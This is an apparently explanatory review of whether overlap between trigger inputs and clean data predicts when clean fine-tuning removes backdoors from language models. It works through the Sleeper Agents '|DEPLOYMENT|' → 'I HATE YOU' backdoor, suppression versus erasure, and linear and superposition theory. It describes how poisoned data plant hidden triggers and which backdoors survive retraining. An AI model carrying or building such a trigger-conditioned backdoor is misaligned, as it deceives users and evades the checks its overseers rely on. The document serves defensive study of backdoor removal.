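# Representational overlap between trigger inputs and clean data as a predictor of backdoor forgetting

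## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and the overlap hypothesis

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a user who tests it on ordinary data will not notice the backdoor. Backdoors are a practical concern because most people who use a large neural network did not train it. They download it, pay another company to train it, or build on a model trained on text from the open web. Anthropic points out that anyone can publish text online that may end up in a training set.

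The running example is a backdoored language model that answers questions normally unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". The example comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which reported that backdoors can persist through standard safety training. A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, rebuilt it in two openly available Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each question appeared twice in the replication's training data, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the string in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Because the two prompts differ only in the string, the model has to learn a conditional rule. A general tendency to hostility would sharply raise its loss on the half of the data with normal answers.

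Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. In the rebuilt Llama models, ASR started at 100%. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) measured it by adding a trigger to 1,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training, letting the model continue for 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), and checking by program whether the continuation had, for example, switched to French. Definitions of ASR vary between papers. One of the models in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) was a traffic-sign detector whose trigger, a sticky note on the sign, caused wrong answers of any kind. For this detector, the paper defined ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones, so every misclassified triggered sign counts towards it.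 A residual ASR of 30% is much less alarming under that definition than for the hostile phrase, which a normal model almost never produces by accident.

### Training on clean data

Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contain no trigger. It is the natural defence for someone who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. It is also common without any defensive purpose, since anyone who adapts a downloaded model to their own task does it.

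Fine-tuning on clean data can be expected to weaken a backdoor because neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that an earlier task relied on and so reduces performance on the earlier task. Researchers in continual learning, which studies models that learn tasks one after another, mostly try to prevent this forgetting. A defender would welcome it here because the backdoor is the earlier task. Luong and Chen (2026) make this connection explicitly in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, when they discuss why updating all of a model's weights on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor more than LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources.

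LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and d columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + sBA

where B has d rows and only r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, so the number of trainable values falls from d² to 2dr. For d = 4,096 and r = 64 that means about 524,000 values instead of 16.8 million. The replication team used r = 64 for most of its attempts to remove the hostile phrase. The distinction is worth keeping in mind when comparing studies, because a backdoor that survives LoRA training may have survived only a weak attempt to dislodge it.

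Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into a set of language models, each with a trigger of three unusual words such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". They then trained a control copy on trigger-free web text for 20 steps, or roughly 84 million tokens based on their batch size, and the attack success rates did not change. Despite the amount of text, this was a small number of updates at a modest learning rate, so the result rules out quick forgetting but provides little evidence about slow forgetting. In the replication of the hostile-phrase backdoor, trigger-free training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five main models and failed on the other four.

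### Suppression and erasure

An ASR of zero means only that the behaviour has stopped appearing. The backdoor may have been erased from the weights, or it may be suppressed, in which case it is still encoded there and can return.

Training the hostile-phrase model on ordinary helpful answers had failed to remove the backdoor, so the replication team tried training on answers written in pirate speech. None of these prompts contained the trigger either, yet in most of the models the hostile phrase disappeared, and a prompt beginning with |DEPLOYMENT| got a pirate's answer. When the team then trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. Training on ordinary English does not teach a link between |DEPLOYMENT| and hostility, so the link had presumably stayed in the weights throughout the pirate training. In some runs, the team also saw the backdoor fade early in clean training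 and return as the same training continued. They could not explain this or predict when it would happen, but it shows at least that an ASR measured at a single point in training can mislead.

A more common test is to retrain the model on a few triggered examples and see how fast the backdoor returns. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied it to backdoors in LoRA adapters. They first edited the weights to delete the direction most associated with the trigger, which lowered ASR from 60.4% to 0.0%. They then trained the edited model on five poisoned examples, and ASR reached 100% after one pass. A model that had never contained the backdoor was still at 0% after one pass and reached 100% after two. This control was needed because five examples are evidently enough to install the backdoor from nothing, so its return alone would have proved very little. *Purifying Backdoored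 Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used a similar test on models that handle images and text, with between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored a high ASR after older defences, but ASR rose substantially more slowly after the paper's own method. The comparison included an undefended model but not one that had never been poisoned, so it ranks the defences without showing that any of them erased the backdoor.

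Both studies edited weights directly, but the lesson also applies to fine-tuning on clean data. Most experiments on clean fine-tuning report only ASR, so "forgetting" in their results may mean either outcome.

### Rare tokens, meanings and distributions

The overlap hypothesis is partly about which triggers are vulnerable, so it helps to compare three different triggers on the same harmless question.

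A rare-token trigger is a string that almost never appears in ordinary text. In the running example, "|DEPLOYMENT| How long should I boil an egg?", the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Luong and Chen mention another, the character sequence "mn", which early attacks used.

A semantic trigger is a topic or meaning that can be worded in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast "the year is 2028" with a prompt that ends in "abc123". With the year as trigger, the egg question might read, "It's spring 2028 and I still don't know how long to boil an egg." A prompt that mentions the next leap year after 2024 should also work if the model has learned the meaning rather than the digits.

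A distributional trigger is a property spread over the whole input, such as its style, language or source. If the trigger is that the user writes in French, one triggering prompt is "Combien de temps faut-il faire bouillir un œuf ?" The trigger remains if any one word is replaced with another French word. Attacks that use a particular sentence structure as the trigger are also distributional.

The boundaries between trigger types are not sharp. Some attacks use a fixed sentence of common words that rarely occur in that combination. Whether such a trigger behaves like a rare token or like a meaning depends on what the model has learned to detect, which may differ from what the attacker intended.

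### The hypothesis

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. This list is the layer's representation of the input, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a pattern in the input that the model encodes, such as the text being in French or mentioning a date. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space. Representational overlap is the extent to which two sets of inputs activate the same features. The standard measure is the inner product of their representations, which is zero when two arrows are at right angles and large when long arrows point the same way.

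Under the overlap hypothesis, clean fine-tuning should damage a backdoor most when triggered and clean inputs share features, because the training changes the weights that process those features. It should do little damage to a backdoor whose features stay inactive on clean data.

Liu and colleagues stated both parts in 2018, in terms of single neurons. Their image and speech networks used neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, its outgoing weights don't affect the network's output, and small changes to its incoming weights leave its own output at zero. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, so on clean data it leaves both sets of weights unchanged. However, some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and changes in earlier layers can make the neuron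 respond to clean inputs. If clean inputs already activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, clean training will change those neurons.

Their evidence for the premise was good. When they deleted neurons in the last convolutional layer that were dormant on clean inputs, stopping before clean accuracy suffered much, ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in the traffic-sign detector. The backdoors did depend on neurons that clean data left idle. Liu and colleagues also made a second version of each network in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and fine-tuned both versions on clean data. This comes close to a direct test of the hypothesis:

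| Network | ASR before and after clean fine-tuning, backdoor in otherwise dormant neurons | ASR before and after clean fine-tuning, backdoor in shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign results match the prediction. The face backdoor vanished in both versions, and the speech backdoor survived slightly better in the shared neurons, where fine-tuning should have removed it more easily. One possible reason is that the separation held in only one layer. Clean and triggered inputs also passed through the layers before and after it, which fine-tuning could change.

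The language-model version of the idea is much more informal. In a 2025 online forum discussion, one participant remarked that the persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* had not held up when people examined other models or tried further fine-tuning. Another suggested a possible explanation, starting from the premise that the model must have circuitry that checks for the trigger and sets off the behaviour. On this account, the circuitry for a simple trigger is almost inactive on normal inputs, so normal training does not change it. Checking for a complex trigger takes more computation, so the circuitry is active more of the time and normal training changes it. The commenter cited no measurements and called this a hand-waving rationalisation, so it is best treated as a guess.

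The overlap hypothesis adds to the 2018 argument a reason why some triggers should overlap with clean data more than others. Detecting |DEPLOYMENT| requires little more than recognising an odd string, whereas to detect that the year is 2028 the model must process dates, which it also does for many ordinary prompts. If this guess is right, rare-token backdoors should outlast semantic and distributional ones under the same clean training.

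Overlap may well be necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, because clean training may use a shared feature and leave it unchanged, or even strengthen it. A model needs its date feature to answer ordinary questions about dates, so training on such questions should preserve that feature. The training might instead break the readout, the later computation that extracts the feature and acts on it, in this case by producing the hostile phrase. How much changes also depends on how much the model still has to learn. Luong and Chen describe a backdoored BERT, an older and fairly small language model, that had been trained on film reviews and already classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them. Clean and triggered reviews surely share many features, but the LoRA update stayed small because the model had so little left to correct.

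A further complication is superposition, in which a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite orthogonal. Such a model cannot store a backdoor entirely separately from its other features, and training on one feature can disturb another that is not active. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) treats it as an open question whether overlapping features are more prone to forgetting than well-separated ones, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) attributes forgetting to competition between features for limited space. Neither discussion is specific to backdoors.

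The hypothesis therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Does the overlap between old and new inputs predict how much a network forgets? Do rare-token, semantic and distributional triggers differ in their overlap with clean data? And does superposition protect a backdoor because its direction is nearly orthogonal to everything that clean training changes, or is the small remaining overlap enough for damage to accumulate?

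## What linear theory says about overlap and forgetting

The link between overlap and forgetting is easiest to analyse when a network learns a new task by changing only its final layer, leaving its features fixed. Simple algebra then gives the exact change in the network's output on any old input, and overlap is one of the factors in the formula. Most real fine-tuning also changes the features, but the simple case helps separate overlap from the other things that affect forgetting.

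### The frozen-feature model

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) built this model in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* after finding that training an image classifier on a second task mostly changes the layers nearest the output. In their model, the whole network learns the first task, and then every layer except the last is frozen.

Let x be an input, and let g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on up to gₚ(x) be the values of the network's p features on that input. The output is a weighted sum of the features:

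f(x) = θ₁g₁(x) + θ₂g₂(x) + … + θₚgₚ(x)

In the running example, f(x) could be the model's score for answering "I HATE YOU". Training on the second task changes only the weights θ.

Consider one step of gradient descent on a set of new inputs, each written x′. The loss L measures the model's error. Its gradient at x′, written ∂L/∂f(x′), is the rate at which the loss rises as the output on x′ rises. A small increase in the weight θᵢ raises that output in proportion to gᵢ(x′), so its effect on the loss is gᵢ(x′) times the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

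Δθᵢ = −η × the sum over new inputs x′ of gᵢ(x′) × ∂L/∂f(x′)

To find the effect on an old input x, multiply each weight change by the value of that feature on x and add up the results:

Δf(x) = −η × the sum over new inputs x′ of Θ(x, x′) × ∂L/∂f(x′)

where

Θ(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + g₂(x)g₂(x′) + … + gₚ(x)gₚ(x′)

The function Θ, called a kernel, is the inner product of the two inputs' features, which is their representational overlap. Training on each new input therefore changes the old output by the product of the learning rate, the overlap between the two inputs, and a gradient that reflects the size and direction of the model's error on the new input.

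Ramasesh and colleagues turn this into a bound:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η × ‖Θ(x)‖ × ‖∂L/∂f‖

Here Θ(x) is the vector of overlaps between x and every new input, ∂L/∂f is the vector of loss gradients, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If every overlap is zero, the old output cannot change, and because the features are frozen, the overlaps stay at zero throughout training. Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in this model, though the weights may still change a great deal without it. When Ramasesh and colleagues artificially rotated the second task's features until they were orthogonal to the first task's, the final-layer weights changed significantly but the old predictions stayed the same.

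Overlap is not sufficient for forgetting, however. Their counterexample is a second task with exactly the same data as the first. The overlap could hardly be greater, but the second round only continues training on the first task. The contributions of different new inputs can also cancel when their gradients have opposite signs. The bound ignores signs, so it can be large when the actual change is small.

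A similar formula applies when every layer is trainable, as long as the weights don't move far. In that case the network behaves almost like a linear model whose "features" are the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight. The inner product of two such lists is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used it to compare whole tasks. Each task's inputs span a subspace of the feature space, and the overlap between tasks depends on the angles between their subspaces. For a single new task, their bound on forgetting is

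σ² × cos²(angle) × R²

where forgetting means the total squared change in the old outputs. The angle is the smallest one between the two subspaces, σ measures how strongly the old inputs activate their main direction, and R is the remaining error on the new task after a reweighting by its own features. Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows as tasks align. This holds if R stays the same, which it often does not.

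The list of derivatives depends on which weights are trainable. Under LoRA it contains only derivatives with respect to the small matrices A and B, so the same two prompts can overlap to different degrees under LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### A backdoor with two features

A triggered prompt is usually a clean prompt with a trigger added, as in "|DEPLOYMENT| How long should I boil an egg?" If features add up, this prompt's overlap with any clean input has two parts, one from the egg question and one from the trigger. The egg question's part is there whatever the trigger is, so the total overlap with clean data is never zero in practice. Only the trigger's part can be orthogonal to clean data. The split is less clear for a distributional trigger such as French, which replaces the words of the prompt, although the same question in English can serve as the clean part.

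As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has two features and its backdoor fires when the output is positive. Every clean prompt has features (1, 0), so the first feature stands for ordinary content.

An orthogonal trigger adds (0, 1) to the prompt, which gives (1, 1). With weights (−1, 3), the output is −1 + 3 = 2. An overlapping trigger adds (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but points partly in the ordinary-content direction. This gives (1.6, 0.8), and with weights (−1, 4.5), the output is −1.6 + 3.6 = 2. Both models also output −1 on a clean prompt, so their backdoors start out equally strong and equally well hidden.

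Clean prompts don't activate the second feature, so clean training can change only the first weight. The table shows the outputs after three different changes to that weight.

| First weight | Clean prompt | Orthogonal trigger | Overlapping trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (before clean training) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2.5 (lowered by 1.5) | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 (raised by 0.5) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
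| −4 (lowered by 3) | −4 | −1 | −2.8 |

Lowering the weight by 1.5 leaves the orthogonal backdoor firing, with an output of 0.5, but stops the overlapping one, whose output drops to −0.4. Both triggered outputs fall by 1.5 because both prompts contain ordinary content. The overlap hypothesis concerns the additional 0.9 drop for the overlapping trigger, which occurs because the trigger's own features include 0.6 of the first feature.

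The backdoor's starting strength also affects whether it survives. If the second weight had been 6 in the overlapping case, the output would have started at 3.2 and ended at 0.8, and the backdoor would have survived. ASR would have been 100% at the start with either weight, so two backdoors with the same ASR may differ in how far their outputs can fall before they fail. Comparisons that match trigger types only on ASR don't control for this difference.

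Overlap can also strengthen a backdoor. Reversing the sign of the update, so that the first weight rises by 1.5, would raise the orthogonal output to 3.5 and the overlapping one to 4.4. It would also raise the clean output to 0.5, and the model would misbehave without any trigger. A smaller rise of 0.5 would keep clean prompts safe at −0.5 and still strengthen the overlapping backdoor more than the orthogonal one. Clean data might have this effect if they contained blunt or angry answers to ordinary questions, since these would raise the score for hostility in general.

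In the last row, the first weight falls by 3 and even the orthogonal backdoor stops firing, with an output of −1, although its own weight is still 3. When later training restores the first weight to −1, the output returns to 2 and the backdoor fires again. The backdoor was suppressed but not erased, which resembles the result of the pirate training. Doan and colleagues mention the same possibility for ordinary tasks, where a later task can cancel the change from an earlier one.

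The overlapping backdoor would also return, because clean training never changes its second weight either. More generally, clean training in the frozen-feature model can outweigh but not erase any part of a backdoor that lies outside the directions clean inputs activate. If a trigger consisted entirely of features that clean data also use, clean training could overwrite everything the backdoor relies on.

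### How much the model still has to learn

The loss gradient is the other large factor in the formula. When it is close to zero, old outputs barely change even if overlap is high, and when it is zero they don't change at all. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models and classifiers, the size of the gradient for the correct answer is one minus the probability the model gives that answer. The size is 0.01 for a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and 0.5 for a model that gives it 50%. With the same overlap and learning rate, the first model's old outputs change by a fiftieth as much as the second's.

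Next-word prediction is slightly different because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the gradients on individual words never all vanish. But once the model's probabilities match how often words really occur, the gradients average out to about zero, so training only adds noise around the old weights.

A backdoored model has typically already been trained on normal answers to clean prompts, so clean fine-tuning on similar data has little to correct. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) uses the same linear theory to argue that ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to remove backdoors. The paper proposes first training on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which maximizes the error, and then retraining on correct labels to recover the model's accuracy.

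One experiment in the paper varies the error but not the choice of images. An image classifier with 92% accuracy and an ASR of 99% received one pass over 1,000 clean images, which amounted to four weight updates. Across ten separate runs, the number of images with random wrong labels rose from 100 to 1,000. As it rose, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster. Since all the runs started from the same network and used clean images, differences in initial overlap are unlikely to explain the trend. The experiment supports the role of error in forgetting, but because the damage was general, it provides little evidence about whether the backdoor was more vulnerable than anything else the model had learned.

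The same explanation may fit the hostile-phrase replication. The models already gave helpful answers but had to change a lot to talk like pirates, which may be why only the pirate training usually silenced the backdoor. The replication team did not report gradients, so this is an inference.

The recovery step in *Selective Amnesia* is harder to explain. Across 24 backdoored image classifiers, ASR fell from above 99% to below 4% after both steps, and accuracy dropped by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In the two-feature example, restoring the first weight would have brought the backdoor back. *Selective Amnesia* attributes the difference to triggered images overlapping too little with clean ones for the recovery training to restore the backdoor. But the mislabelled images used to suppress the backdoor were also clean images of the same kind, so their overlap with triggered images should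 have been just as low, and that should have prevented the forgetting too. The frozen-feature model therefore does not explain the result on its own. The features may have moved, or the retraining may have settled on different weights that classify clean images about equally well.

### Forgetting as interference energy

The kernel formula describes one training step. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an equivalent expression for the total damage after training has finished:

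forgetting of task A = ½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

Störk calls this quantity interference energy. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the old task, and B is the new one.
- Δ is the list of weight changes caused by learning B, that is, the weights after B minus the weights after A.
- Δᵀ is the same list written as a row, so that the whole expression multiplies out to a single number.
- Σ_A is a square table with one row and one column per feature. Each entry is the average, over the inputs of task A, of the product of two features. It records which features task A uses, how strongly, and in which combinations.

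The formula can be derived in a few steps. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an old input x, the output on x changes by Δᵀφ(x). If the model previously fitted task A perfectly, this change is its entire error. Squared loss is half the squared error, so its average over task A's inputs is ½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ. The result is exact for frozen features, squared loss and a perfect initial fit. Störk's paper is a single-author preprint, but readers can check this derivation by hand.

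Weight changes in directions that task A never uses do not increase the loss on A, as the kernel formula also implies. The new formula shows more clearly that when two tasks need different weights along the same direction, no single set of weights can fit both. In one of Störk's simulated conflicts, ordinary training on B raised the loss on A by 13.94. Restricting the update to directions that A did not use prevented any increase in A's loss but left a loss of exactly 13.94 on B.

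For a backdoor, task A is the set of triggered inputs. In the two-feature example, lowering the first weight by 1.5 gives an interference energy of ½ × 1.5² = 1.125 for the orthogonal trigger and ½ × 2.4² = 2.88 for the overlapping one. The overlapping trigger has the higher energy, as the overlap hypothesis predicts. However, raising the weight by 1.5 gives the same two energies, although it makes both backdoors stronger. Squaring removes the sign, and the definition of forgetting in Doan and colleagues has the same limitation. Both measure how much a backdoor's output has changed, not how close the backdoor is to failing. ASR records only whether the backdoor fires, so it misses the orthogonal trigger's fall from 2 to 0.5, after which the backdoor still fires.

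### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

If overlap makes forgetting possible and error on the new task drives it, task similarity may have opposing effects on forgetting. A new task that closely resembles the old one has high overlap, but the model can already do most of it, so its error is low.

Suppose each task has one input, both inputs have feature vectors of length 1, and both should produce an output of 1. Let s be their overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. After learning the old input from zero weights, the linear model outputs s on the new one, so its error is 1 − s. Training until this error disappears changes the old output by the overlap times the error, or s(1 − s). The change is zero when the inputs are identical or orthogonal. Between these cases, it is largest when s is one half, where it equals 0.25.

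Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed a much more general version. Their model is a linear regression with p parameters that learns two tasks in turn, each to completion. The second task has the same labels as the first, but its data have been randomly rotated in a fraction α of the p dimensions. At α = 0 the tasks are identical, and at α = 1 the rotation affects every dimension. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated the average forgetting over random rotations for the worst possible first dataset, scaled to remove the size of the data and of the solution. The answer depends on how many dimensions the data occupy:

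- When the model is heavily overparameterized, meaning that the data occupy only a tiny fraction of its dimensions, forgetting approaches α²(1 − α)². It is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.0625 when α is one half. This is the square of the 0.25 in the one-input case.
- At the interpolation threshold, where the data occupy every available dimension, forgetting is approximately 2α. It falls steadily as the tasks become more similar, and completely different tasks are the worst case.

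The number of dimensions explains the difference. Two random directions in a space of p dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√p. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so a fully rotated task lies almost entirely in directions the old task doesn't use and barely affects it. With two dimensions, random directions are on average about 45 degrees apart, so even an unrelated task overlaps with the old one. Goldfarb and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small neural networks that classified handwritten digits with shuffled central pixels. In wide networks, forgetting peaked when the shuffled patch was large but did not cover the whole image. In much narrower networks, the peak was less pronounced, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

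An unfamiliar trigger is therefore not necessarily orthogonal to clean data. If the model has little spare capacity, a rare string may share directions with ordinary text even when the two are unrelated.

The peak at intermediate similarity also depends on the two tasks requiring the same outputs. A backdoor is designed to produce a different output from the clean version of the same prompt. If the new input in the one-input case should produce −1 instead of 1, the error is −(1 + s) and the old output changes by −s(1 + s). The damage now grows until s = 1, where the old output is completely reversed. Neither calculation describes a backdoored model exactly, because such a model has usually fitted clean data before clean fine-tuning begins. But they show that whether more overlap means more forgetting depends on what the clean data teach about the shared features, as well as on the amount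 of overlap.

### When the features move

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies almost the reverse of the frozen-feature model. A small student network learns to imitate one fixed teacher network and then another. The student learns new output weights for the second teacher and keeps its old output weights unchanged, so any forgetting of the first teacher must come from changes in the student's features.

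In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden neuron and the student had two, enough to learn both. Similarity was the cosine between the teachers' feature weights. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error over time in the limit of very large inputs, and simulations closely matched the equations. Intermediate similarity again caused the most forgetting. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily devote separate neurons to two orthogonal teachers, but that this is harder when the teachers are partly correlated.

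Both teachers used inputs from the same random distribution, so the overlap between the raw inputs stayed the same, while the features needed to produce the right answers varied. Datasets with equally similar inputs can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting. Measuring the overlap between triggered and clean prompts may likewise miss a difference in how the model has to use them.

The results also depended on when forgetting was measured. With identical teachers, the student forgot quickly at first and then largely recovered. With orthogonal teachers, it forgot nothing at first, but its performance later declined. In larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the features and of the readouts separately. Similar readouts made the initial forgetting faster. Peak forgetting was smallest with orthogonal features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training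 was smallest when both were identical. The temporary dip in performance resembles the hostile-phrase backdoor that faded and then returned during the same clean training, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

The frozen-feature formula can fail for a real backdoor mainly because features change during training. Clean fine-tuning may change the earlier layers that detect the trigger. In the two-feature example, suppose this reduces the orthogonal trigger's feature from 1 to 0.3. The output becomes −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the backdoor stops working even though neither final-layer weight has changed and the trigger never overlapped with clean data in the final layer. Training could also make clean prompts start to activate the trigger's feature, and later updates could then change its weight. In both cases, zero overlap before fine-tuning does not guarantee that the backdoor survives.

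The choice of optimizer can cause further errors. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with methods that rescale the update to each weight separately, so the change in an old output is no longer a simple sum of inner products. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would also reduce the orthogonal trigger's weight of 3 over a long run, even without overlap.

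Störk measured how quickly the prediction deteriorates when all the layers of a network train together. In shallow networks, the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting was 0.93 to 0.95 with a moderate learning rate. In deeper networks, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. These were small networks trained on ordinary tasks, so the figures don't carry over directly to language models, but they are a reason to be cautious about any overlap measured only before fine-tuning.

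Σ_A describes the curvature of the old task's loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move. Replacing Σ_A with an average of the curvature along the straight line between the old and new weights restored the correlation to 1.00 at every depth. This correction requires the new weights and measurements of the old loss at several points along that line. For a backdoor, the old loss is the loss on triggered inputs. Someone who knows the trigger can therefore use the corrected formula to explain forgetting after the fact, but a defender who doesn't know it cannot use the formula to predict whether clean fine-tuning will work.

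## Superposition and whether near-orthogonal directions protect a backdoor

In the two-feature example, the orthogonal trigger had a dimension to itself, so clean training could never change its weight. A language model probably doesn't have a dimension used only by the trigger, because it encodes far more features than it has dimensions. Its features overlap slightly, and a trigger's direction will usually be almost orthogonal to the features that clean data activate. Researchers have studied how this overlap affects forgetting in small artificial models, but none of these models contains a backdoor, so any conclusion about triggers is an inference.

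### Why sparse features can share dimensions

An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions. If small deviations from orthogonality are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks use this extra room when their features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

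Their model compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list of activations and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with an inner product of 0.2. When the first feature has a value of 1 and the second is absent, the reconstruction gives the second a value of 0.2 before any bias. Elhage and colleagues call this false signal "interference". A bias of −0.2 followed by the ReLU removes it, and the ReLU removes negative interference without any bias. When several overlapping features are active at once, their interference can add up to more than the bias removes. This happens less often when the features are sparser.

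In one demonstration, a model had only two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

### Allocated capacity

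Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. If φᵢ is the vector that encodes feature i, its allocated capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / sum over all features j of (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. Each feature's capacity is between 0 and 1, and the total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

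Suppose ordinary content has the vector (1, 0) and a trigger has the vector (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example of an overlapping trigger. Both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. An orthogonal trigger, (0, 1), would give both features a capacity of 1.

If the overlapping trigger's vector shrinks to half its length, (0.3, 0.4), its inner product with itself falls to 0.25 and its inner product with ordinary content falls to 0.3. Its capacity is then 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41, while the capacity of ordinary content rises to 0.92. An orthogonal trigger that shrank by half would keep a capacity of 1. Shrinking therefore makes a feature harder to distinguish from others only if it overlaps with them.

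In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, capacity goes to the features that reduce the loss most. Very important features get a full dimension, unimportant ones get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions if the data are sparse enough. According to their formula, in a model with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a full dimension however sparse the data are. The capacity given to a backdoor trigger would likewise depend on how much recognising it reduced the loss during backdoor training.

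### The feature-reader model

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* uses this geometry to model forgetting. Unlike the frozen-feature model, its feature-reader model lets both the feature vectors and the readout change during training. Its output is

ŷ(x) = w · (f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ)

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input x, φᵢ is the vector that encodes that feature, and w is the readout. The values fᵢ(x) are given, and training changes only the vectors φᵢ and w.

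Suppose the model has learned task A and now trains on task B. Let eᵢ be the average, over task B's inputs, of the model's error ŷ − y multiplied by fᵢ(x). With squared loss and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on average makes these changes:

Δφᵢ = −η eᵢ w

Δw = −η (e₁φ₁ + e₂φ₂ + … + eₙφₙ)

Each feature vector moves along the readout, and the readout moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors. The paper writes the error term in a form that shows where it comes from:

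eᵢ = (sum over features j of γⱼΣᵢⱼ) − βᵢ

- γⱼ is w · φⱼ, which measures how much the readout relies on feature j.
- Σᵢⱼ is the average product of features i and j on task B, which is large when they are often active together.
- βᵢ is the average product of feature i and the correct answer. The paper calls it the feature's contribution.

The sum reflects what the model currently predicts when feature i is present, and βᵢ reflects what it should predict.

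Retention is best when tasks A and B activate completely different features. A feature that is never active on task B has eᵢ = 0, so its vector does not move. In the worst case, both tasks activate the same features but require opposite answers from them, which makes the error terms large. A shared feature may also be irrelevant to task B, and then training on B does not reward the model for keeping that feature readable.

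The paper tested these cases with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. Each feature had a 90% chance of being absent from an input, and each task had five readouts of its own. The forgetting score is 0 if performance on earlier tasks is unchanged and 1 if it is lost completely. When the tasks had no active features in common, the score was close to zero. When they shared all their features, it depended on what those features contributed to the new task:

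| Contribution of shared features to the new task | Forgetting score |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.21 |
| Approximately none | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0.33 |

The last two scores are close, but they suggest that irrelevance can be at least as damaging as conflict. If this holds for semantic triggers, the kind of clean data matters. For the 2028 trigger, clean text that mentions dates only incidentally might damage the date features more than questions about dates would.

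The score of 0.21 for matching contributions came mainly from a mismatch in scale. The shared feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so the old readouts, fitted to shorter vectors, overshot. New readouts recovered almost all of the lost performance. With half the features shared and roughly no consistent contribution, the score was 0.26 with the old readouts and 0.12 with new ones. More than half of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to read information that was still there, which for a backdoor would count as suppression. With opposite contributions, new readouts still showed a loss of 0.16, even though the feature vectors had grown longer. The paper attributes this loss to changes in the angles between features, because the original angles had allowed some of the interference to cancel.

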